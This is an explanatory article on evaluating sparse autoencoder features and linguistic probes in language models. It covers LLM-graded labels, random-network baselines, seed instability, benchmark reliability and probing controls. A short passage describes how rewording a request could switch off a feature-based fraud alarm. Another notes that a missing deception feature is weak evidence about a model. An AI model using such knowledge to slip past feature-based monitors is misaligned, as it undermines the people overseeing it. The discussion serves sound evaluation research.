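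When all directions were equally common, three of the four designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions. One of them, BatchTopK, matched only 3 of the 3,200 directions with a cosine above 0.8, while plain TopK recovered 99.9%. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real models, explained variance was about 71%. TopK then recovered 43% of the directions and the other designs 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. Unlike real features, the artificial ones were independent of one another, but Korznikov and colleagues expect correlations to make recovery harder.

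### How language models write and grade labels

In a real model nobody knows the right directions, so researchers ask instead whether people or language models can make sense of what the SAE found. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on a large collection of text and record where the feature is active.
2. Show a language model some of the passages that activate the feature, with the active tokens marked, and ask for a short description.
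3. Give that description to a second language model and ask it to predict the feature's behaviour on other passages.
4. Score the description by how well the predictions match the recorded activity.

The second model's task depends on the scoring method. In simulation, which Bills and colleagues introduced in 2023, the model predicts how strongly each token activates the feature, and the score is the correlation between its predictions and the true values. This takes a lot of computation and a capable model. Detection takes less computation because the model only decides whether a passage contains any token that activates the feature. In fuzzing, the model decides whether the highlighted tokens in a passage activate the feature.

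A detection score can be high even when a label is too broad. Suppose a feature responds only to the word "mortgage" but its label is "words about money". The test has 50 passages that activate the feature and 50 random passages that do not. The judge marks all 50 activating passages because mortgages involve money. If 4% of ordinary passages mention money, it also marks 2 of the random ones. Recall, the share of activating passages that the judge marks, is 100%. Precision, the share of marked passages that activate the feature, is 50 out of 52, or about 96%.

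| Label | Passages in the test | Recall | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Words about money" | 50 activating, 50 random | 100% | 96% | 98% |
| "Words about money" | 50 activating, 50 about loans and banks but without "mortgage" | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| "Words about money" | 100,000 ordinary passages, 100 of them activating | 100% | 2.4% | 96% |
| "Fixed-rate mortgages" | 50 activating (10 of them about fixed rates), 50 random | 20% | 100% | 60% |

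The label is nearly perfect in the first test but no better than chance in the second, where the passages that do not activate the feature resemble those that do. On ordinary text, the judge produces about 40 false positives for every true positive, because money is a far more common subject than mortgages. Accuracy remains high because most passages have nothing to do with money and the judge classifies them correctly. Testing with random passages therefore penalizes labels that are too narrow but barely penalizes those that are too broad.

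This kind of test is common. Korznikov and colleagues, for example, had GPT-4o-mini write a label from up to 15 of the passages with the highest activations, then tested the label on 50 activating and 50 random passages. Broad labels for narrow features are also easy to find. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) shows an example from the larger of the Pythia models, a family of open language models. The feature's label refers to economic concepts, development and business, but the active word in all three of its top examples was "Development", once followed by "Authority". Three examples are too few to settle what the feature responds to, but an obvious next test would be whether it activates on passages about business that lack the word.

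### Finding the odd sentence

A feature can also score badly either because it has no clear meaning or because the first language model described it poorly. Paulo and Belrose remove the description and adapt the word intrusion test to sentences. They trained four TopK SAEs, each with 32 features active at a time, on MLP outputs in SmolLM2 135M, a very small language model. Each question has five passages of 32 tokens. Four activate the feature to a similar degree, and the fifth, the intruder, activates other features but not this one. The active tokens are highlighted in the four passages, and a similar number of random tokens are highlighted in the intruder.

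On 56 features, people found the intruder 65% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. A third of the features scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. In the published version, Paulo and Belrose extended the sample to 105 features, and the human average was 64%. Scores for individual features are much less certain than the average, because people answered only 10 to 20 questions about each. With 15 questions, a score of 65% has a margin of error of about 24 points.

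Across the 56 features, people's accuracy on the intruder test correlated more strongly with Claude Sonnet 3.5's accuracy (0.84) than with label scores from fuzzing (0.69) or detection (0.50). Claude's correlation was higher partly because it answered the same questions as the people. Fuzzing probably does better than detection because its judge, like the people, sees which words are highlighted.

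The test also shows how a feature's meaning changes with activation strength. People's accuracy rose to 78% when the passages came from the top tenth of a feature's activations, so labels based only on the strongest examples make features look clearer than they are. In a variant, all five passages activated the feature, but one did so at a different strength. When that passage was a weak example among the strongest ones, Llama 3.1 70B picked it out 51% of the time. This should have been hard if features had one meaning and were simply on or off.

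A feature can pass the intruder test without representing anything abstract. If it responds only to the word "mortgage", that word is highlighted in four passages and a random word is highlighted in the fifth, so the intruder is obvious. The test also doesn't show whether the language model had to learn the feature. Researchers need a null comparison for that.

### Features of networks that have learned nothing

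If good labels depended on what a model had learned, an SAE trained on an untrained model should get bad ones. Heap and colleagues made this comparison with Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK SAEs on the hidden states of five versions of each model:

- The ordinary trained model.
- A model with random numbers for all its weights, including the table of token vectors. The numbers in each matrix had the same mean and variance as the trained ones.
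- A model that kept the trained token vectors but had random weights everywhere else.
- The model as it was before its first training step.
- A control with trained weights, in which each occurrence of a token received a new random vector, so that no word had a stable representation.

Llama 3.1 70B wrote labels for 100 features from each SAE and graded them by fuzzing. The score was the AUROC, which is the probability that the judge ranks a correctly highlighted example above an incorrectly highlighted one, so 0.5 is chance. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped across layers, while the control stayed near chance. In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower than the trained ones, and this gap narrowed as models grew.

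The control suggests why random networks do so well. In every other version, a word starts with the same vector wherever it occurs, even if that vector is random. Suppose the input is a sum of a few directions, $x=Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are directions and most entries of $z$ are zero. A random matrix $W$ turns this into $Wx=(WD)z$. The same few nonzero coefficients now multiply new directions, the columns of $WD$, so an SAE can find those instead. Networks also contain nonlinear steps, and in toy experiments Heap and colleagues found that random networks could make data look even sparser. They left open which effect matters more in transformers.

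The examples from random networks fit this account. One feature is active on the word "small" in all its top passages, and its label describes adjectives of size. Another is active on "tasks", and its label describes responsibilities and jobs. These labels are broad but not absurd, because the features do respond to recognisable words. But it would be a mistake to conclude from the first label that training had taught the network a concept of size.

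Heap and colleagues also measured how a feature's activity spreads over different tokens. If $p_t$ is token $t$'s share of the total activity in the feature's top examples, the entropy is

$$H=-\sum_t p_t\log_2 p_t.$$

A feature that responds only to "small" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to four words has 2 bits. In trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, while features of random models stayed tied to one or a few tokens. Trained models also had features that responded to many tokens and still earned good label scores. The average label score does not show this difference, so Heap and colleagues present their result as a flaw in the measurement rather than claiming that SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in random models.

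Other studies had found a clearer separation between trained and random networks. Bricken and colleagues reported in 2023 that label scores distinguished trained single-layer transformers from random ones. Karvonen and colleagues found in 2024 that SAEs recovered much more meaningful structure about chess from trained networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues reply that text differs from chess, because a rare word usually has a specific meaning, while a useful chess concept need not be rare. A comment in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?* summarises replies from several interpretability researchers, who accepted the result but thought that the labelling procedure explained part of it. That criticism is compatible with Heap and colleagues' conclusion, which concerns labelling procedures of this kind.

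### Random parts inside the SAE

Korznikov and colleagues left the language model unchanged and randomised part of the SAE. In one baseline, the decoder's feature directions stayed fixed at random values while the encoder was trained. In another, the encoder's weights stayed random, so chance largely determined what activated each feature, and training adjusted only the activation thresholds and the decoder. In the "soft-frozen" baseline, the decoder directions could change, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting value.

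The soft-frozen SAEs came close to ordinary ones on Gemma-2-2B. With the BatchTopK design, their average label score was 0.88, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs, and they matched or exceeded the fully trained SAE on a test of editing facts through the features. With the JumpReLU design, their explained variance was 0.79, compared with 0.85 for full training. Korznikov and colleagues' examples from the soft-frozen and frozen-encoder SAEs include labels as abstract as "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals".

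However, the soft-frozen baseline is only partly random. When training moves a feature direction as far as the baseline allows, the direction has the form $d=0.8r+0.6u$, where $r$ is the random start and $u$ is a perpendicular direction chosen by training. In 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02, so $r$ will be almost perpendicular to any direction the model really uses. But $u$ can point along that direction, giving $d$ a cosine of about 0.6 with it. The result shows that label scores barely distinguish such partly aligned directions from fully learned ones, but it does not show that random directions are just as good.

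The stricter baselines, which address that question, did worse. Explained variance fell to 0.58 with a frozen decoder and 0.60 with a frozen encoder, and only about 30% of the frozen encoder's features had label scores above 0.7. In the editing test, the fully trained SAE scored 0.72 to 0.74 at most settings. The frozen decoder scored 0.57 to 0.62, and the frozen encoder scored 0.63 in the setting with 160 active features.

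On one measure, where a probe had to recognise a concept from the single most relevant feature, the frozen decoder matched the fully trained SAE at 0.70, and the frozen encoder reached 0.65. Korznikov and colleagues explain that with tens of thousands of features to choose from, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance. They describe their findings as a criticism of evaluation methods rather than a verdict on SAEs, and suggest that new SAEs should have to beat these baselines clearly.

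### Choosing what to compare with

Similar false positives have occurred with most interpretability methods. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 neuroscience study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis showed apparently significant brain activity because the researchers had run many statistical tests without correcting for the number of tests.

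The paper repeats the exercise on a version of BERT with random weights, using 300 sentences from film reviews. It correlates the main directions of variation at each layer with whether a review is positive. Several correlations pass the usual threshold of $p<0.05$, but with 200 such tests, we would expect ten to pass by chance. The standard Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.00025 for 200 tests. According to the paper, its correlations would probably not pass the corrected threshold.

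A correction of this kind would not have changed Heap and colleagues' result, because labels for random networks predict activity far better than chance, and more data would only make that clearer. A label's score therefore also has to beat the score for a randomised network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several such comparisons, including randomising the whole network, reinitialising a single block, rotating the representation at random and using a partly trained version of the model. These comparisons are useful for testing different claims. A random rotation, for example, is a severe test for a claim about individual dimensions but a mild one for an SAE, which can learn the rotated directions.

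Even a feature that passes all these tests may be one of several equally good ways to describe the same hidden states. The paper describes this as the deeper problem and calls it non-identifiability, meaning that the data do not determine a unique explanation. Researchers can check how serious the problem is for SAEs by training the same SAE twice.

### How much depends on the seed

The random seed determines an SAE's initial weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) changed only the seed and kept the language model, the text and its order the same. To compare two SAEs, they paired each feature in one with a feature in the other to maximize the average cosine similarity, once using encoder weights and once using decoder weights. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities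 were at least 0.7.

Two SAEs with 32,768 features each, trained on the same layer of Pythia 160M from different random seeds, shared 42% of their features. Two SAEs with 131,072 features each, trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. Comparing SAEs from more seeds increased the share of features with a counterpart only slowly. Among nine SAEs for the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in any one had no counterpart in the other eight.

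The overlap between seeds was greater for SAEs with an L1 penalty than for TopK SAEs, grew with longer training, and shrank as the number of features increased. Earlier studies had found that more than 90% of features were shared between seeds, but they used smaller SAEs with an L1 penalty on GPT-2, an older model. The designs that had become standard were among those with less overlap.

Unshared features had lower label scores on average, but some scored well. One, labeled "abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations", had a detection score of 0.865. Its assigned partner in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 to it, and the partner's vague label scored 0.56. The first label may well correctly describe when its feature is active. But an auditor who had trained only the other SAE might have found no such feature, and would have been wrong to conclude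 that the model did not represent these citations. Likewise, the absence of a deception feature from an SAE is only weak evidence that the model does not represent deception. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating an SAE's features as one useful way to divide up the hidden states, rather than as a complete list of what the model uses.

Later work makes the instability look less damaging. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated the probability that a feature similar to each one would appear in a new training run. The features likely to reappear carried most of the information needed to reconstruct hidden states and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable features had little effect individually, and most responded to rare surface forms of text.

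Gerasimov and colleagues also found that unstable features reflect structure that recurs across seeds. SAEs trained with different seeds can find the same low-dimensional subspace but divide it into different directions. A claim about the subspace may then be reproducible even though a label for one direction is not. Anyone who publishes a label could report how often the feature reappears with other seeds, so that readers would know whether the label describes the model's structure or depends on a particular SAE training run.

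### What SAEBench measures

Designers of SAEs need to compare many versions, and most use SAEBench, a collection of tests that Karvonen and colleagues first released in December 2024. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) examined six of its measures by repeating each one on the same SAE with different random seeds, following the scores as SAEs trained, and comparing some of the measures with the ground truth on artificial data.

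If five repeated runs on one SAE have a standard deviation of $s$, single scores from two SAEs differ reliably only if the gap between them exceeds about $2.78\times\sqrt{2}\times s\approx3.93s$. For label scores, $s$ was 0.004, so the gap has to be at least 0.016.

| Measure | What it tests | Smallest reliable gap | Other findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | Whether one or a few features are enough to predict an attribute such as profession, on 5 datasets | 0.035 with one feature, 0.012 with five | Follows true quality on artificial data but can reach its ceiling early |
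| sae-probes | The same on 113 datasets | 0.004 with one feature, 0.008 with five | The most reliable measure, though weak at separating versions of one design |
| Label score | Whether a language model can predict activity from the label | 0.016 | Needs real language, so the artificial data cannot test it |
| RAVEL | Whether editing features changes one fact about an entity and leaves others alone | 0.004 for the combined score | Needs a real language model, so the artificial data cannot test it |
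| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether removing features harms the probe for one class more than probes for related classes | 0.083 with 50 features, where the average score is 0.094 | Falls as training continues if many features are removed |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether removing features frees a biased probe from a misleading cue | 0.031 with 10 features | Ranked a perfect SAE below 11 of 35 trained ones |

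Chanin trained 35 SAEs on the artificial data, which came from 16,384 known features, and built a perfect SAE from the true directions. At its usual setting, TPP had essentially no correlation with how well an SAE's directions matched the true ones. SCR had a positive correlation when the test removed 10 features, but when it removed 50 or more, better SAEs tended to score lower. Chanin advises against using either metric. Sparse probing did much better, but in the easiest version of the test its accuracy exceeded 0.99 for almost every SAE, even though the SAEs differed considerably in quality.

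Small improvements were hard to detect. Chanin trained four variants of one design with three seeds each, and only seven of 34 scores differed between the variants by clearly more than chance. Four of the seven measured reconstruction, which Korznikov and colleagues had shown with artificial data to be a poor guide to whether an SAE finds the right directions. Different measures also gave almost unrelated rankings of similar SAEs, with an average rank correlation of 0.08, compared with 0.44 for very different SAEs.

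Chanin measured these thresholds on the same layer of the same Gemma model as the random baselines, so they help in interpreting the baseline results. In Korznikov and colleagues' overall comparison, the baselines scored 0.69 on single-feature probing and full training scored 0.72, a gap smaller than the 0.035 needed to separate two single scores. The label scores, 0.88 for the baselines and 0.90 for full training, differ by slightly more than their threshold. Full training may therefore produce slightly better labels, but the label score's repeatability doesn't show that it measures the right thing, because it could be just as repeatable on a random network.

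### When someone chooses the words

None of these tests uses text chosen to mislead the SAE. That matters if, for example, a company uses a feature labelled "requests for help with fraud" to raise an alarm, because someone trying to avoid the alarm would look for a small change of wording that switches the feature off without changing the request.

The sparsity rule affects how easily this can happen. With the ordinary ReLU rule, which only sets negative outputs to zero, a small shift $\delta$ in the hidden state can change a feature's value by at most the length of its encoder weights times the length of the shift:

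$$|z_i(h+\delta)-z_i(h)|\le\lVert w_i\rVert\,\lVert\delta\rVert.$$

TopK has no such limit. Suppose it keeps two features and the three largest encoder outputs are 5.00, 3.01 and 3.00. If a tiny shift in the hidden state swaps the last two values, the list of active features changes, with one feature dropping from 3.01 to zero and another rising from zero to 3.01. JumpReLU can produce a similar jump when an output crosses its threshold. An alarm based on the encoder outputs before the sparsity rule is applied would avoid these jumps, but it would respond to many weak signals.

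An attacker can change only the words, but a new word may change the hidden state substantially. Li, Srinivas and colleagues study attacks on SAE features in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). To find out why an attack succeeded, a researcher has to check the hidden state and the model's answer as well as the feature. If the hidden state and the answer barely change but the feature switches off, the SAE is fragile. If the hidden state changes substantially, the language model itself may be sensitive to the wording, and a different SAE might not help. The researcher also has to confirm that the label still fits the new text, because a feature should switch off when the text no longer contains what its label describes.

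Simple rewording is enough to expose some failures. The feature for "mortgage" with the label "words about money" stops activating when the writer uses "home loan" instead, even though the label fits the new text just as well. Its recall was 100% in every test above because all the activating passages contained "mortgage". To find the error, an evaluator has to start from the label, collect texts that fit it in as many different words as possible, and count how many activate the feature.

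## Whether a property can be decoded from the representation

In probing, a researcher chooses a property and then tests whether a classifier can predict it from the hidden states. A sparse autoencoder reverses this order, since its features are found first and labeled later. Barez and colleagues write that probing was at its height between 2016 and 2019, when researchers tried to extract syntactic categories, semantic roles and sentence length from many networks. The probes often reached high accuracy, and researchers have since disagreed about what that accuracy shows about the network.

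### A probing experiment from start to finish

Part of speech is the usual test case. In "The bank approved my loan", "bank" and "loan" are nouns and "approved" is a verb. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, probed for it in ELMo, a language model slightly older than BERT. ELMo gives each word a fixed vector and then adjusts it to the context in two further layers. The experiment had four steps:

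1. Freeze ELMo, so that the experiment cannot change its weights.
2. Run it on the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text in which every word has one of 45 part-of-speech tags, and store the first contextual layer's hidden state for each word.
3. Train a classifier on 39,832 sentences to predict each word's tag from its hidden state alone.
4. Measure accuracy on sentences outside the training set.

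The simplest classifier for step 3 is linear:

$$p(\text{tag} \mid h) = \mathrm{softmax}(Ah + b).$$

Each row of $A$ holds the weights for one tag, so a tag's score is a weighted sum of the numbers in $h$. The softmax turns the 45 scores into probabilities. On ELMo's first contextual layer, this probe got 97.2% of the tags right.

There are three possible explanations for that figure. ELMo may represent parts of speech simply, with nouns in one region of the space and verbs in another. The hidden states may instead contain only simpler information, such as the identity of the word and its neighbours, and the probe may have learned to tag from nearly a million labelled words. Or the probe may have detected a property that merely accompanies part of speech. Most English words nearly always have the same tag, so a vector that identifies the word "loan" is enough to predict "noun", even if it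 contains nothing about the word's role in the sentence. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of "walk", which a probe can learn to tag as a verb without any information about syntax.

Accuracy alone cannot distinguish between these interpretations. Hewitt and Liang also passed ELMo's fixed word vectors through contextual layers with random weights, which had learned nothing about how words combine. A linear probe on their output still reached 96.3% accuracy.

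### Control tasks and selectivity

To measure how much a probe can learn by itself, Hewitt and Liang gave it a task in which grammar is no help. For every distinct word in the vocabulary, they drew a tag at random, with common tags more likely than rare ones. "Loan" might become a preposition and "approved" a numeral. Each word then keeps its random tag wherever it occurs. A probe can do well on this control task only by recognising each word and memorising its tag, and it can do no better than chance on words missing from the training data. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

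$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real tags} - \text{accuracy on random tags}.$$

| Probe on ELMo's first contextual layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, with $A$ restricted to rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

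The probe with 1,000 hidden units is the most accurate of the four on real tags, at 97.3%. It beats the linear probe by 0.1 points, or about 40 of the 40,117 words in the evaluation set, but it uses more than a million weights, compared with about 46,000 for the linear probe. With that many weights, it can also reproduce 92.8% of an arbitrary assignment of tags to words. It could have learned the real tags in much the same way, so its accuracy on them is weak evidence that ELMo organises words by part of speech. The linear probe reproduces only 71.2% of the random tags, so its much higher accuracy on real tags must come largely from regularities in the vectors, such as verbs lying near other verbs. The linear probe's result is therefore stronger evidence, even though its accuracy is slightly lower.

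Selectivity does not measure how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the representation. A selectivity of 4.5 shows only that the larger probe did not need the regularities that the linear one exploits, and it may still have used them. The same ambiguity arises in a harder task, finding the word on which each word depends grammatically. A network with one hidden layer scored 92.3%, compared with 89.0% for the simplest probe, but it scored 93.0% on the control version, so its selectivity was slightly negative. Hewitt and Liang thought that the simpler probe could not extract some information about sentence structure, and in such cases they would accept a more complex probe with its settings tuned for selectivity. Smaller hidden layers and penalties on large weights often raised selectivity with little loss of accuracy. Dropout, the most popular way to constrain a probe, did not do so reliably.

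The control also determines which shortcut the experiment can detect. Assigning each word a random tag exposes a probe that relies on word identity, but other tasks have other shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes on hidden states from a model's step-by-step reasoning to predict whether a state will help the model recover when researchers patch it into another run. States early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis did better with the real labels, by an average of 0.284 in AUROC for one model and 0.263 for the other.

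A more basic objection is that accuracy on random labels depends on the representation as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) extracts tags by prompting the language model instead of training a separate classifier. The method reached 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real ones. Selectivity would rank it as the worst of the methods compared, but the paper's other tests pointed to the opposite conclusion. The paper attributes the conflict to the false assumption that a representation cannot help with random labels. Any representation in which words are easy to tell apart makes it easier to memorise a tag for each of them.

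Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes for part of speech were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first contextual layer (97.2%) than on its second (96.6%), but selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 versus 26.0). This could mean that the second layer represents part of speech just as well and only makes words harder to identify, but selectivity can't confirm that.

### Counting the effort

Selectivity varies with the size and settings of the probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) proposed measuring how many bits it takes to communicate the labels to someone who already has the hidden states. A probe that gives the correct label probability $p$ lets the sender transmit it in $-\log_2 p$ bits, so better predictions shorten the message. The receiver does not have the trained probe, so the total must also include the bits needed to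 convey it.

One method, the online code, covers this cost indirectly by sending the tags in blocks. The first $t_1$ tags cost $\log_2 K$ bits each, where $K$ is the number of possible tags. Both sides then train the same probe on the tags sent so far, use it to encode the next block, and retrain it on everything sent up to that point:

$$L = t_1\log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2 p_{\theta_i}\bigl(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\bigr).$$

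Here $\theta_i$ is the probe trained on the first $t_i$ examples, $x$ stands for the hidden states, $y$ for the tags, and $t_S$ is the total number of tags. Suppose there are 100 words and two possible tags, and the first ten words' tags take one bit each. If the property is easy to decode from the hidden states, a probe trained on ten examples might give each correct tag a probability of 0.9. The other 90 tags then take 0.15 bits each, for a total of about 24 bits. If the probe has to memorise, it might still do no better than chance after ten examples, so the next 40 tags take 40 bits. Even if it then reaches a probability of 0.95, so that the last 50 tags take only about 4 bits, the total is 54. The second probe ends up predicting better, but its code is more than twice as long because it needed more examples to predict well.

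Voita and Titov found this pattern in ELMo, using a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code length, real tags (kilobits) | Code length, random tags (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed word vectors | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| First contextual layer | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| Second contextual layer | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

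Without a probe, the message would take more than 5,000 kilobits. On the fixed word vectors, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, yet the random tags took far more bits. Across ten probe settings, accuracy on this layer was higher for the random tags in eight, but the real tags always had the shorter code. The variational code, another method, explicitly counts the bits needed to encode the probe's weights and prunes units that don't save enough bits to justify keeping them. It gave similar code lengths. On the word vectors, the pruned probe for real tags kept 33 and 49 units in its two hidden layers, while the one for random tags kept 214 and 137.

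Description length also separates trained networks from random ones more clearly than accuracy does. On a larger set of part-of-speech data, the online code took 462 kilobits with the fixed word vectors, 192 with ELMo's first contextual layer and 294 with a version whose contextual layers had random weights. The random layers achieved 62% of the trained layer's saving over the fixed vectors. They had learned nothing, but they mix each word's vector with those of its neighbours, and neighbouring words help predict part of speech. Attributing the whole saving to what ELMo learned about grammar would therefore considerably overstate how much it learned.

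### What the word alone does not reveal

A short code shows that the tags are easy to learn from the hidden states, but the probe may still be using word identity. The obvious check is to probe a baseline $B$, such as the fixed word vector, and subtract its score from that of the representation $R$, but Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) explain in *Conditional probing* how this can mislead. Suppose 90% of the words in a text have only one possible tag, the other 10% have two equally likely ones, and the representation encodes the tag for the ambiguous words only. The baseline probe scores 95%, because it gets all the unambiguous words right and guesses half of the ambiguous ones correctly. The probe on the representation gets all the ambiguous words right, but if it guesses only 30% of the others correctly, it scores 37%. The difference is −58 points, even though the representation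 contains exactly the tag information that the word alone does not provide.

Conditional probing gives the baseline to both probes and fills the place of the representation with zeros in one of them:

$$\mathrm{Perf}([B; R]) - \mathrm{Perf}([B; 0]).$$

In the example, the probe given both inputs scores 100% and the probe given only the word vector scores 95%, so the representation contributes five percentage points.

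Hewitt and colleagues used the method to answer the question about ELMo's layers, measuring performance in bits per word instead of accuracy. With simple subtraction, the first contextual layer provided 0.20 bits about coarse part of speech beyond the fixed word vectors, and the second provided 0.16. With conditional probing, the figures were 0.22 and 0.20. The first layer still provides more, but half of the original gap came from information that the word vectors already contain. In RoBERTa, part-of-speech information seemed to decline in the later layers, but conditional probing showed that the decline was mainly in the part available from the word itself. Results for named entities and sentiment hardly changed. The method removes only the confounds that a researcher includes in the baseline, so a probe could still be relying on sentence position or another correlate left out of it.

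### The objection from information theory

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, questioned the purpose of all these controls. Researchers usually describe probing as finding out how much information a representation contains about a property. The standard measure of this is mutual information, the reduction in uncertainty about the tag $T$ on learning the representation $R$:

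$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T\mid R).$$

$H(T)$ is the average number of bits needed to specify a tag, and $H(T \mid R)$ is the average number someone still needs if they know $R$ and can draw every possible conclusion from it. BERT computes its vectors only from the sentence, so they cannot contain more information about the tags than the sentence does. They should not contain less, because two different sentences will practically never produce identical vectors, so in principle one could reconstruct the sentence from them. Hence $I(T;\mathrm{BERT}(S)) = I(T;S)$ for every sentence $S$ and every property. If probing measures information, we therefore know before running a probe that the vectors contain as much information about the property as the sentence does, and the result describes the language rather than BERT.

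The argument also reverses the usual advice about simple probes. Any probe $q$ gives a lower bound on the mutual information,

$$I(T;R) \ge H(T) - H_q(T\mid R),$$

where $H_q$ is the probe's average loss in bits. A better probe gives a tighter bound, so researchers should always use the best one they can train. On this view, "the probe learned the task" is not a rival explanation at all. Pimentel and colleagues also doubted that control tasks penalise the right thing. The ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table, and memorising words is part of knowing a language.

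The reply is that information in this sense ignores the work needed to use it. Hewitt and colleagues compare a document with its encrypted version. Both have the same mutual information with the document's topic, because the definition allows unlimited computation, including breaking the code. Giving each sentence its own serial number would also preserve all the information, but nobody would want to classify text from serial numbers. They therefore use a measure that restricts the reader to a family $\mathcal{V}$ of functions, such as linear classifiers:

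$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(T\mid R) = \inf_{f\in\mathcal{V}}\mathbb{E}\bigl[-\log f[R](T)\bigr].$$

V-entropy is the expected loss of the best predictor in a chosen family, such as linear classifiers. V-information is how much this loss falls when the predictor is given the representation. Unlike mutual information, it can grow as a network processes its input. For example, decrypting a document adds no information about its topic, but it lets a linear classifier identify the topic. BERT may make a sentence's grammar accessible to a linear classifier in the same way.

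Pimentel and colleagues anticipated this reply. They accepted that BERT might make syntax easier to extract and urged researchers to define ease of extraction rigorously, but did not attempt a definition themselves. Their experiments show why the notion is needed. In theory, BERT's vectors cannot contain less information than a fixed word vector, because the word can be identified from them. But in six of eleven languages, large probes did no better on BERT than on fixed vectors from the fastText method, and usually did worse. In Turkish, 0.36 bits of uncertainty about part of speech remained with BERT and 0.23 with fastText. Even the best of 50 trained probes had not learned, from the available data, to extract all the information in BERT's vectors.

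The proof is correct, and it means that no one can claim a representation contains a property without specifying the family of probes and the amount of training data. *Pareto Probing* (2020) goes further and argues for optimising accuracy and complexity together, because a researcher can game either one alone. A large enough probe will eventually score well on almost any representation that preserves the text, and a probe that always outputs the most common tag has minimal complexity.

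Specifying a linear probe also separates whether a property can be decoded from whether individual dimensions can be named. Rotating the hidden states can leave no dimension that anyone can name, but a linear probe can do exactly as well as before because its weights can be rotated to match.

### Properties that the task did not need

Even a simple probe that passes every control may recover a property that the model has no use for. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, created such cases deliberately. They trained sentence encoders on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. From a standard dataset, they kept only the 69,652 training pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense never varied, so it could not help an encoder choose among the three answers.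 For comparison, they trained the same encoders on the same number of ordinary pairs.

A probe then had to tell past from present in new sentences, where guessing would give 50% accuracy. For one encoder, accuracy was 82.79% after training on past-tense pairs only and 82.93% after ordinary training. Results were similar for subject number and object number. The probe could not have reached these accuracies by memorising words, because the verbs and nouns that carry the property did not overlap between its training and test sentences. The automatic rule used to select pairs by tense agreed with the standard tense labels only 89% of the time, but the task could still have taught the encoders only a little about tense.

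Most of the information about tense came from the pretrained GloVe vectors that the encoders started with. When they started with random word vectors instead, accuracy on tense fell from 82.48% to 61.40% in a version trained on the full dataset. It was still above chance, by about the same amount whether or not the training data varied in tense. Training on data in which a property never varies does not push an encoder to either use or discard that property.

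An artificial task shows the same thing more simply. Ravichander and colleagues had an encoder judge whether two strings began with the same letter, "a" or "b", and inserted a "c" at random into half the strings. The "c" was irrelevant to the task, but a probe could detect it well above chance. Encoders with smaller hidden states kept less of this information. The experiments covered only small networks that predate transformers, but one such case is enough to show that a decodable property isn't always needed for the task.

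### Predicting the representation from the properties

Probe accuracies for different properties are also hard to compare. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, give an example from a speech model, wav2vec2, in which a probe identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%. The tasks have different numbers of possible answers and different levels of difficulty, so the figures do not show which property shapes the hidden states more. Their encoding probe reverses the direction. It predicts the hidden state from a list of properties by ridge regression, a linear regression that penalises large weights, and measures the share of variance left unexplained:

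$$UV = \frac{SS_{\mathrm{res}}}{SS_{\mathrm{tot}}} = 1 - R^2,$$

where $SS_{\mathrm{res}}$ is the squared error of the prediction, $SS_{\mathrm{tot}}$ is the total squared variation of the hidden states, and $R^2$ is the usual measure of fit. They then remove one group of properties and fit the regression again. The increase in $UV$ is what that group contributes beyond all the others. In wav2vec2, removing the speech sounds did more damage than removing the speaker, although the speaker was easier to decode.

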